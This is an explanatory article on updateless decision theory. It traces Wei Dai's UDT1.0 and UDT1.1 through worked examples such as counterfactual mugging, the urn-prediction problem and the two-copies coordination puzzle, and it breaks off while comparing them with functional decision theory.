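# Updateless decision theory: UDT1.0, UDT1.1 and the cost of choosing a whole policy

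## Choosing an action versus choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to act based on its starting beliefs, before it observed anything. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making. He wanted a theory less prone to paradox than existing ones. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates that post to August 2009 and a revised version, UDT1.1, to February 2010, when Dai published *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In the 2009 version, the agent uses its starting beliefs to judge single actions, while in the 2010 version it uses them to judge complete plans that cover every situation it might meet.

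### Observations, policies and expected utility

An *observation* is all the input the agent has when it decides. Dai represents it as a bit string containing all of the agent's memories and sensory data, so what the agent remembers from yesterday is part of its observation today. A *history* is the sequence of observations up to a given moment, and the agent may have to act after any history.

A *policy* maps every possible observation or history to an action. "Stop on red, go on green" is a policy for a driver who can see two colours. It includes an action for green even if every light the driver meets is red. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy in much the same way, except that their histories also list the agent's past actions. If an agent follows a fixed policy without randomising, its observations determine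 its past actions, so a list of observations is enough.

The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its observations into account, and its *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards. The agent updates from prior to posterior by calculating the probability of each hypothesis H after an observation O as P(H and O) / P(O), with both terms taken from the prior. For a fair coin, the prior probability of heads is ½, and the posterior probability is 1 once the agent has seen the coin land heads.

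The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. The expected utility of studying is

P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail).

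A student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Calculating his chance of passing if he studies requires an interpretation of "if", which differs between the two main theories of rational choice.

In both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent updates on what it has observed and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Causal decision theory calculates an action's expected utility from what would probably happen if the agent intervened to perform it, leaving unchanged the probabilities of everything the action cannot causally affect. Evidential decision theory instead treats the action as further evidence and calculates expected utility conditional on taking it.

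These theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is already inside them. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. On LessWrong, the predictor in such puzzles is usually called Omega. Omega predicts choices very reliably, and in the puzzle below it is also perfectly honest.

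### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum, devised a problem in which causal and evidential agents give the same answer and an updateless agent gives a different one. He described it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), five months before Dai's first post. Dai's version swaps the sides of the coin and gives the agent some money to begin with:

- The agent has $100, and Omega tosses a fair coin.
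- On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100.
- On tails, Omega asks for nothing. It works out what the agent would have done on heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid.

The coin lands heads. Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so it could not have signed a contract binding it to pay. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to gain by paying. He also asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in practically all parallel worlds, if there are any, so that no other version of the agent collects the $10,000.

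The agent acts only if the coin lands heads, so it has two policies to compare. As in Dai's version, utility equals the number of dollars the agent ends up with.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Expected utility under the prior | Expected utility once heads is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 | 0 |
| Refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the prior, each side of the coin has probability ½. Paying is therefore worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100. The difference of $4,950 is the figure Nesov reached by counting only gains and losses. Once the agent has seen heads, tails has probability zero, so paying leaves the agent with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100.

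The first calculation can favor paying even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability p, whichever policy the agent has. Under the prior, paying is then worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000p, so paying is better whenever p exceeds 0.505. This threshold is only slightly above chance because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. The causal agent refuses because handing over $100 now causes nothing good. The evidential agent may agree that paying would be excellent evidence about what Omega would have predicted, but it has already ruled out tails, the only case in which the prediction earns it money. However, if Omega predicts by running a simulated copy of the agent and showing the copy heads, an agent that sees heads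 might itself be the copy. The LessWrong article on updateless decision theory notes that causal and evidential agents who take this possibility seriously can end up paying.

### Dynamic inconsistency

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit in advance to a different choice from the one it later makes. The familiar examples involve impatience. Someone plans in the evening to get up early, then switches off the alarm in the morning because their preferences shift as the reward of staying in bed gets closer. Economists model this as hyperbolic discounting of the future, and the inconsistency disappears if the discounting is exponential instead. In counterfactual mugging, which involves no delay or impatience, the agent wants money both before and after the toss, and changes its mind only because it has learned how the coin landed.

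How early the agent must be asked depends on the theory it follows. An evidential agent that regards its choice as strongly correlated with Omega's prediction will promise to pay at any time until it learns the result of the toss. A causal agent will promise only before Omega scans it to make the prediction, because only then can the promise influence what Omega finds. After the scan it refuses, even if nobody has seen the coin. The evidential agent therefore refuses only because it updates on the coin, while the causal agent also refuses because it treats a finished prediction as beyond its influence. Dai's theory removes both reasons because the agent does not discard the tails branch, and it counts a prediction of its choice among the things that depend on its choice.

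People disagree about whether the agent should pay, and Nesov ended his post with a question about it. One reader who favoured paying imagined the coin landing the other way and Omega announcing that it would have handed over $10,000 if the agent had been willing to pay after losing the toss. The reader argued that anyone in that position would wish to have been a payer, and that being a payer means paying when asked. Another reader objected that the coin had already landed and that no payment could now raise the chance of a prize. Defenders of causal decision theory have a more careful form of this objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for Newcomb's problem, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Applied to Omega's request, the objection is that the agent would do well to become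 a payer but would still be making a mistake when it paid. A defender of UDT denies that paying can be a mistake if the agent would do well to become a payer.

### What "updateless" means

An agent is *updateless* if it evaluates its choices by the prior and uses its observations only to determine which part of its policy applies. When Omega asks for the $100, the updateless agent compares 5,050 with 100 and pays. It uses the observation "heads" to determine which instruction to carry out, but keeps the tails branch in the calculation.

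An agent can use evidence without updating its beliefs, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent sees the list of balls drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. It receives a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. That gives ½ at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would state the same numbers. The two methods agree because nothing that happens after one sequence of draws depends on what the agent would have said after another. This condition fails in counterfactual mugging, where the payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

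The condition can also fail without a coin or a superhuman predictor. The LessWrong article describes Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount anyway. Carrying out the threat now would leave Alice worse off and recover nothing, so a causal agent in her place lets the matter go. Standard game theory also rules out retaliation, because it requires a plan to remain sensible at every point the game could reach, including points the plan was meant to prevent (the *subgame-perfect* condition). An updateless Alice evaluates the policy of retaliating under her prior. If Bob would hardly ever steal from someone who retaliates, she rarely has to carry out the threat and the policy is worth having, so she retaliates when he does steal.

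Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on its prior. A comment under Nesov's post introduced a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. With Nesov's amounts, the expected gain is 4,950 × (1 − p) from a policy of paying Omega and 10,000 × p from a policy of refusing, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that has just met Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, but if it is updateless it still weighs No-mega at the old probability. Nesov's original puzzle leaves No-mega out, and the answer "pay" assumes a prior in which such beings are rare.

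### One action or one policy

An agent that evaluates its choices by the prior could be choosing a single output or a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for each. In the first, the agent receives an input X, computes an expected utility for every possible output Y, and returns the output with the highest value. In the second, the agent computes an expected utility for every mapping f from inputs to outputs. This calculation does not depend on any input, so when X arrives, the agent only looks up the output that the best mapping assigns to it.

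A similar distinction appears outside updateless theories. Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory from single choices to long sequences of them, and found one natural extension of causal decision theory but two of evidential decision theory. An evidential agent can treat either its next action or its entire policy as evidence about the world.

The smallest case that shows the difference has two observations and two actions. Suppose Omega changed the game so that it asked for money on tails as well as on heads. An agent that has seen heads and evaluates single actions has two candidates, "pay" and "refuse". An agent that evaluates policies has four:

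| Policy | On heads | On tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | pay | pay |
| B | pay | refuse |
| C | refuse | pay |
| D | refuse | refuse |

A third observation would leave the number of actions at two and double the number of policies to eight.

The calculations also need different information. Write U(A) for the expected utility, under the prior, of an agent that follows policy A, and likewise for the others. An agent that compares policies needs only the four numbers U(A), U(B), U(C) and U(D). An agent that has seen heads and wants the value of the single action "pay" does not yet know whether it is looking at A or at B, because it has not settled what it would do on tails. It needs a probability q that it would also pay on tails, given that it pays on heads, and the value of paying is then

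q × U(A) + (1 − q) × U(B).

Calculating the value of refusing requires a probability of the same kind, to weigh C against D. These probabilities concern the agent's own behaviour in a situation it is not in. The LessWrong article counts the agent's beliefs about what it will do among the important inputs to an updateless calculation. The original counterfactual mugging requires no such belief, because the agent acts only on heads and each action therefore corresponds to exactly one policy. Both ways of calculating lead the agent to pay.

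## 2009: the first version, which chooses one output at a time

UDT1.0 is the algorithm in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the Timelines Wiki, the post does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, seemed unlikely to publish his own timeless decision theory soon. Dai combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some of his own.

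### The agent as a subroutine

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which he calls S. S has access to its own source code, receives an observation X, and must return an output string Y. Dai also represents each possible world as a program, called a *world program*, which calls S wherever the agent acts. The output of S affects the world as any subroutine's result affects the program that called it.

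If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y and continues running with it. Dai calls the results the *computational consequences* of Y. The *logical consequences* also include effects on programs that never call S but contain another subroutine whose output is mathematically related to S's. That subroutine might be written differently but always return the same output, return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S only on some inputs.

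A few days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrated such a tie with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Someone who knows the exact initial state of both machines but has not done the multiplication is unsure what either will display. If they learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, they can conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could travel between the planets. Two copies of S with the same input are related in the same way. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs.

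### The formula

The agent may not know which program its world is, so S contains a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. It also contains a utility function U over their *execution histories*, which are complete records of what happens when the programs run. U assigns a number to each vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1, E2 is one of P2, and so on. Each vector describes how every world on the list turns out.

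When S receives X, it considers every possible output Y in turn. For each one, a subroutine called the *mathematical intuition module* estimates the probability P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) that the programs would run in exactly that way if S returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the vectors. S returns the output with the highest total.

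McAllister writes the probability as M(X, Y, E), where E is the whole vector, to show explicitly that it depends on both the input and the output. For each pair of X and Y, the probabilities must add up to 1. Dai has S look inside the world programs to estimate these probabilities. McAllister points out that the formula does not require this, because the module only needs enough information about the programs to produce probabilities.

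The prior has no symbol of its own in the formula. Dai introduces it by way of the agent's preferences. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, he represents its preferences by a probability for each world program and a separate utility function for each. With w1 for the probability of P1 and u1 for the utility function on its histories, this amounts to

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

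The weights w1, w2 and so on are the prior, and S never revises them when it receives X. P_Y represents a separate uncertainty about how each program would run if S returned Y.

A utility function on whole vectors can also express preferences that a weighted sum cannot. For example, an agent that wants Shakespeare's plays to survive in at least one world cares less about saving them in P2 if they already survive in P1. Dai suggests that, by default, an agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, because nobody can rule out the cosmologist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", the hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically.

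LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT1.0 as evidential decision theory with the observations left out. An evidential agent that has observed o picks the action a that maximises E[U | A = a, O = o], while UDT1.0 maximises E[U | A = a]. Here, "A = a" must mean that S returns a on the input it actually received.

Taken literally, the formula requires a brute-force search through every possible output string. Dai says he described it this way for simplicity and that a real agent would need a cleverer way to find the best output.

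### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes the result of the coin toss as its input, so it represents two worlds, each with prior probability ½. It works as follows:

1. Set the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin is heads, call S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", subtract $100.
3. If the coin is tails, run a prediction subroutine on S and the input "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", add $10,000.

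Suppose the coin has landed heads, so S has received the input "heads" and is comparing "give $100" with refusing. In the heads world, step 2 uses S's output directly, which leaves the balance at $0 or $100. The output also matters in the tails world, because the prediction subroutine in step 3 receives the code of S and the input "heads", and predicts what S would return.

Dai does not specify how the subroutine does this. If it runs S on "heads", the prediction is a computational consequence of the agent's output. If it reasons about S in some other way, the connection is logical, and the mathematical intuition module has to estimate how strong it is. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S returns "give $100", and b the probability that Omega predicts payment if S refuses. Then

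EU(give $100) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a

EU(refuse) = ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b.

With Dai's payoffs, paying is better whenever a − b is greater than 0.01, though he says only that the output must raise the chance of a favourable prediction by a large enough margin. If the module treated the prediction as independent of the output, a and b would be equal and refusing would be better by 50, even though the agent had not updated on the coin. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on the module's estimate as well as on the prior. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, makes explicit the same assumption, that the agent's decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world.

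Dai notes that S can safely ignore a world program that never calls S with X and is logically independent of S's output on X. Such a program adds the same amount to every candidate output's total, so leaving it out doesn't change which candidate has the highest total. If Omega made no prediction, the tails world would meet both conditions, and S would reach the same decision as an agent that had updated on heads. In counterfactual mugging, the prediction makes the tails world depend on S's output, so S has to include it.

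### Predicting the colour of the next ball

Dai's second example is the urn with five red and five white balls, where the algorithm makes the same predictions as an agent that updates. The world program takes a number that encodes one of the 10! (3,628,800) possible draw orders. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours so far and treats the answer as the stated probability of red. It then adds to the score the base-2 logarithm of that probability if the ball is red, or of one minus that probability if the ball is white. The score is never positive, and a score closer to zero is better.

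Suppose the first two balls were red. The prior probability of two reds is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and in the orders that start this way, the third ball is red with probability 3/8. The candidate output y therefore adds

2/9 × [3/8 × log₂ y + 5/8 × log₂(1 − y)]

to the expected score. In all the other orders, the program never calls S with the list "red, red", so y makes no difference there. It also has no effect on the points from other draws. The expression is largest at y = 3/8, which is the posterior probability of red. An agent that updated would drop the factor 2/9, because it would give probability 1 to having seen two reds. But that factor multiplies the score of every candidate equally, so the agent chooses the same y with or without it.

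Dai printed the results of one run:

| Draw | Red balls left | All balls left | Stated probability of red | Colour drawn | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.500 | red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.444 | red | −2.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.375 | white | −2.85 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.429 | white | −3.66 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 0.500 | red | −4.66 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.400 | red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 | red | −7.98 |
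| 8–10 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0 | white | −7.98 |

After the seventh draw only white balls remain, so the agent states 0 and loses no more points. Its final score is −7.98, and would be the same if the balls had come out in any other order. There are 252 equally likely sequences of colours, and the probabilities the agent states for the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, whose base-2 logarithm is −7.98.

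S could find these predictions by deducing that the fraction of red balls left is always the best answer. Dai also suggests a cruder method: generate many random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best, which he expects to be close to the optimum. But S could receive any of 671 lists of colours, and a random function would have to do well on many of them at once, so this would take an enormous number of tries. This method also compares whole policies, whereas the formula in the same post compares single outputs. Both have the same optimum here because the program scores each prediction separately.

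### What the theory leaves open

The mathematical intuition module stands in for a solution to the problem of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that the agent has not had time to compute. Dai describes handling this uncertainty as an open problem, and calls the use of expected utility for it a temporary placeholder.

The agent's own choice is a mathematical fact of this sort. S is a deterministic program, so it returns only one output for a given X, and supposing that it returns any other means supposing something mathematically false. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the module cannot simply deduce what would happen if S returned a different output. It needs some other way to give sensible probabilities. Nate Soares, who later developed a related theory with Yudkowsky, recalled that Dai hoped to solve this by having the agent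 condition on its output, as an evidential agent does, using a probability distribution that covers uncertain mathematical facts. LessWrong's article, which cites Soares's recollection and was last edited in January 2025, says that nobody has yet properly formalised logical uncertainty.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Dai described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a more accurate module could leave the agent worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In Dai's version, the players reason similarly and move one after the other. If the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly, its module can work out the first player's move with certainty. The second player's choice then no longer appears correlated with that move, so it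 defects. The first player expects this and defects too.

Nesov replied that an agent can prove general statements about a program without simulating it, and asked why the second player would bring about mutual defection. Dai answered that in his formulation the second player has no choice, because the module controls whether the simulation runs and the agent does not optimise the module. He also could not simply forbid exact simulation, because it is clearly useful in games such as rock-paper-scissors. UDT1.0 uses the module's estimates to choose the best output, but it cannot choose how the module makes them.

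Dai's second open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. This is easy in his version of counterfactual mugging because the program has a variable for the agent's balance. Someone who cares about their family's health would need a utility function that can find the family in a program's execution history and tell whether it is healthy, even if the program consists only of the laws of physics and a starting state. Dai's theory assumes that somebody has already done this translation correctly.

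### Two early comments about whole policies

Dai proposed a rule for choosing whole policies in a comment under his post. He had been considering two people who each design an AI to face several puzzles, ending with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither AI can see the other's code. He wanted a decision algorithm that would need no exceptions for situations like this. He suggested that S work out the giant lookup table its creator would have written, given enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input. When S receives X, it returns the table's entry for X.

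Such a table is a policy. In counterfactual mugging, a table with the entry "pay" maximises the creator's expected utility at the time of coding, so S pays. But Dai had the creator fill in the table using the creator's own decision theory. Another commenter pointed out that a creator who followed causal decision theory would enter "refuse" if Omega had made its prediction before the coding began, and Dai agreed. Under this rule, the creator therefore chooses among complete policies but does not always evaluate them as an updateless agent would. Yudkowsky objected that asking what the creator "would want" hid all the difficulty in those two words.

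Nesov wrote the other early comment, also in August 2009, under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He defined an updateless theory as one that chooses a whole strategy, or policy, instead of choosing an action separately in each state of knowledge. He admitted that the definition was rather empty. An agent that follows the best strategy has no reason to rewrite itself to follow another, but the definition gives no method for finding that strategy.

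Yudkowsky preferred Dai's version because it makes the correct decision locally, without fixing a strategy for all time from a privileged vantage point. Nesov replied that the local decisions still have to add up to the best overall strategy. Each one has to be made with the others in mind, and a mistake in one can make the best strategy impossible to achieve. He thought the decisions could be coordinated only through the algorithm they share and the logical connections between them. Six months later, Dai published a problem in which UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate its decisions in this way.

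## 2010: UDT1.1 and the problem of the two copies

When Dai explained how UDT1.0 solved puzzles, he often described it as finding the best policy and then following it, but his published formula finds the best output for the one input that S has received. He had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best policy, because S accounts for logical connections between its different runs. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, he described a problem in which this assumption seems to fail, and proposed UDT1.1 as a fix.

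### Two copies, two options

Omega tells the agent that there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

The world program calls S on input 1 and on input 2, then compares the outputs, S(1) and S(2). Both copies run the same algorithm and have the same preferences. If they care about their total winnings, the utility is 20 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match.

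Copies that ignored their numbers could differ only by randomising. If each independently chose A with probability p, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½, so each would win at most $5 on average. By using their numbers, they can win $10 each for certain.

One reader solved the problem by pairing 1 with A and 2 with B, hoping his copy would think of the same pairing. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an algorithm could reach the right answer purely by considering how its outputs are logically connected, and that he had not meant the puzzle to be hard for a person. Another reader suggested that an agent without a habit of making such pairings would try to acquire one. This sounded to Dai like a decision theory that tells the agent to use the best decision theory.

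### Why choosing one output can fail

Suppose the agent has received the input 1. To evaluate A, UDT1.0 needs an estimate of what S(2) would be if S(1) were A. Dai considered both possible answers:

- S(2) would also be A. By symmetry, the two outputs would match if S(1) were B as well. Both options then appear to be worth nothing, and the agent never finds the $20 that the copies could have won.
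- S(2) would be B. By symmetry, the two outputs would differ if S(1) were B as well. Both options then appear to be worth $20, so the agent might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they win nothing.

An estimate between these extremes doesn't help. Suppose the mathematical intuition module gives probability r that the other copy chooses differently, whichever option the agent picks. Then A and B both have an expected utility of 20r, so they tie for every value of r. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, they both choose A. The same rule would have succeeded if Omega had paid them for making the same choice.

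Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), the first in a series of LessWrong posts, describes UDT1.0 as a player that acts as if its choice were independent of its other selves' choices. Dai was more generous to UDT1.0. He let S take account of any connection between its two outputs, and found that neither a perfect match nor a perfect mismatch determined which copy should choose A.

The argument depends on its appeal to symmetry. One commenter rejected that appeal because receiving the number 1 is not the same as receiving the number 2. Without symmetry, the module could make different predictions for A and for B, and the tie would disappear. Dai called the problem only an apparent counterexample.

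### Comparing the four policies

An agent that chooses a whole policy has four candidates, each named below by copy 1's output followed by copy 2's.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy wins | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 | 0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 | 20 |
| BA | B | A | $10 | 20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 | 0 |

AB and BA tie for first place, but both copies must select the same one. If copy 1 selected AB and copy 2 selected BA, both would choose A, and in the reverse case both would choose B. If each copy broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would win only half the time, no better than if they had ignored their numbers.

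Identical copies can avoid this by going through the policies in the same order and choosing the first optimal one. In Dai's example, both select AB, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The rule for breaking ties must not depend on the copy's number. For example, "prefer the policy in which I choose A" would lead copy 1 to AB and copy 2 to BA, and both would choose A.

UDT1.0 also faces a tie, but between two actions, so a shared tie-breaking rule makes both copies take the same action. UDT1.1's tie is between policies, so a shared rule makes both copies select the same policy, which can still assign them different actions.

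### The UDT1.1 algorithm

UDT1.1 works as follows when it receives an input X:

1. Set X aside.
2. Go through every policy the algorithm could implement, and work out what would happen in the world programs if it implemented that policy.
3. Select the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, breaking any tie by a fixed rule.
4. Apply the selected policy to X and return the result.

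The input isn't used until the last step, so both copies do the same calculation in steps 2 and 3. The world programs still have their prior weights, as in UDT1.0.

McAllister writes the set of available policies as I and the expected utility of a policy f in I as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the vectors E of execution histories. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. For each f, these probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds the policy f\* with the highest EU and returns f\*(X). The main change from UDT1.0 is in the mathematical intuition module, where a whole policy replaces the input and output.

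The two-copies problem has one world program, which can run in four ways:

| History | Output of copy 1 | Output of copy 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A | A | 0 |
| H2 | A | B | 20 |
| H3 | B | A | 20 |
| H4 | B | B | 0 |

If the algorithm implements AB, the program must run as H2. So M(AB, H2) = 1, the other three probabilities for AB are 0, and EU(AB) = 1 × 20 = 20. The policy already specifies what the other copy will do, so the module does not have to predict it.

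McAllister defines I as the set of mappings that the algorithm may be implementing, for all it knows. This set need not contain every conceivable mapping. If the agent knew that a fault would always make copy 2 output A, the set would contain only AA and BA, and the algorithm would select BA. An older version of LessWrong's article on the theory emphasised this feature, describing UDT1.1 as a theory for agents that may not fully control their own algorithm and have to gather evidence about the part they do not control.

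### Could a better module rescue UDT1.0?

McAllister argued that some UDT1.0 agents solve the two-copies problem. He made the argument in the discussion under *UDT agents as deontologists*, a LessWrong post that suggests viewing a UDT agent as caring only about whether its act maximises a fixed function. Because Dai had left the mathematical intuition module unspecified, McAllister was free to specify one:

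| Input | Output considered | Value of M | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | M(1, A, H2) = 1 | 20 |
| 1 | B | M(1, B, H4) = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | M(2, A, H1) = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | M(2, B, H2) = 1 | 20 |

The other twelve values of M are 0. McAllister's first list gave H4 in the third row, which is impossible because copy 2 chooses B in H4. He corrected this in a later comment. The error did not affect the choice, since H1 and H4 are both worth nothing.

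With this module, copy 1 compares 20 with 0 and chooses A. Copy 2 compares 0 with 20 and chooses B, so they win $20 without evaluating any policy. Dai's argument does not apply because the module is not symmetric. Copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A whatever copy 2 does.

Nesov called this cheating. In his view, McAllister had started from the answer and then written a module that predicted it. A suitable module can make UDT1.0 choose any action, so the same method could "prove" that some UDT1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice. In this problem, for example, if each copy's module predicts with certainty that the other copy will choose B, both copies choose A and win nothing.

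McAllister answered that he could rule out the losing modules without assuming what the agent ought to do. He proposed three conditions:

- The module is certain which history would follow from each output.
- The agent really gets the utility it expects from the output it chooses.
- If someone interfered with one run and changed its output, while leaving the other run alone, the result would be what the module predicts for that output.

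If predictions must be certain, there are sixteen possible modules, because for each of its own two possible outputs, each copy must predict which of two choices the other will make. McAllister worked through the cases and found that only two modules meet all the conditions. One leads to AB and the other to BA, both of which are winning outcomes. Together, the conditions require each copy to predict the other's actual choice, whichever option it is considering for itself. Each copy then chooses the opposite option, which rules out AA and BB.

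However, both remaining modules meet the conditions. McAllister thought the agent's builder could choose between them with an alphabetical rule, as in UDT1.1. Nesov objected that a builder does not set the module's answers for each game. The module is a general algorithm that examines world programs, and he saw no way for it to assign certainty to either answer from the description of this game. He allowed that it might slightly favor one answer, and that this might be enough.

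A slight difference in probability can be enough to decide a copy's choice. If copy 1 gives probability 0.51 to copy 2 choosing B, whatever copy 1 does, then A is worth 10.2 to copy 1 and B is worth 9.8. But copy 2 must also think that copy 1 is more likely to choose A, and UDT1.0 has no step that ensures the two copies' expectations are compatible.

The three conditions are also too weak for some other games. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes one in which the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay it nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose that, whichever side the agent sees, the module assigns probability 1 to the agent taking $10 on the other side. Taking $10 then appears to be worth $10, and taking $20 nothing. The agent takes $10 on both sides, so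 every prediction is correct and the module meets all three conditions. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it takes $20 on both sides.

McAllister had said he was not optimistic about his conditions working in general. His example does show that Dai's formula does not by itself make UDT1.0 fail the two-copies problem. Nesov's objection still holds, because the example relies on a module that has already solved the coordination problem. UDT1.1 needs less from its module here, which only has to work out what a short program does when both outputs are given. UDT1.1 does need a shared rule for breaking ties, but any fixed rule that ignores the input will work.

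### Agents that are not copies

Dai called his fix straightforward for agents that already have the same source code and preferences. McAllister pointed out that agents with different source code could still choose different policies. Suppose Omega labels one agent ♠ and the other ♣. Each agent can list the four policies and see that two are tied for best. But if the agents represent the symbols differently inside their programs, they may list the policies in different orders and break the tie in opposite ways.

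Some commenters suggested using a conventional order, but they could not agree on one. One of them searched the web and found 4,090 results for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 for the reverse. The problem becomes easy if the agents can communicate or read each other's source code, because they can settle on a common order.

Agents with different preferences are harder to deal with. Dai later described a game for two such agents that are otherwise identical. Each cell below lists the first agent's utility, then the second's.

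| | Second agent chooses C | Second agent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent chooses D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both agents want their choices to differ, but each wants to be the one that chooses D. If each agent selects its favourite pair of choices and plays its part, both choose D and get nothing. A shared rule could select one of the two good outcomes, but it would favour one agent, and Dai saw no principled way to decide which.

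Nesov explained that copies have an easier task than unrelated players because they share a starting point. Before the copies see their numbers, a single agent can choose a policy that controls both of them. He still expected a solution that each player could find from its own position, because people can pose the same coordination problem about agents with nothing in common.

Dai was more pessimistic. Logical correlation had not reliably produced a good outcome even for copies with the same goals, so he doubted it could always produce a good and fair one for agents with different goals. He suggested working from the top down instead, by first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding out how to get them to join.

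### Does functional decision theory choose actions or policies?

Soares and Yudkowsky later developed functional decision theory (FDT), which closely resembles UDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. LessWrong contributors have disagreed about whether FDT includes Dai's 2010 fix.

The equation that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use throughout their paper chooses an action:

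FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is its observation, and V is the utility of the outcome. G is a graph that shows which facts depend on which others, including facts about the outputs of mathematical functions. The "do" operation sets the function's output on x to a and recalculates everything that depends on it. The agent uses x only to choose which output to vary, much as UDT1.0 does, and does not update P on x.

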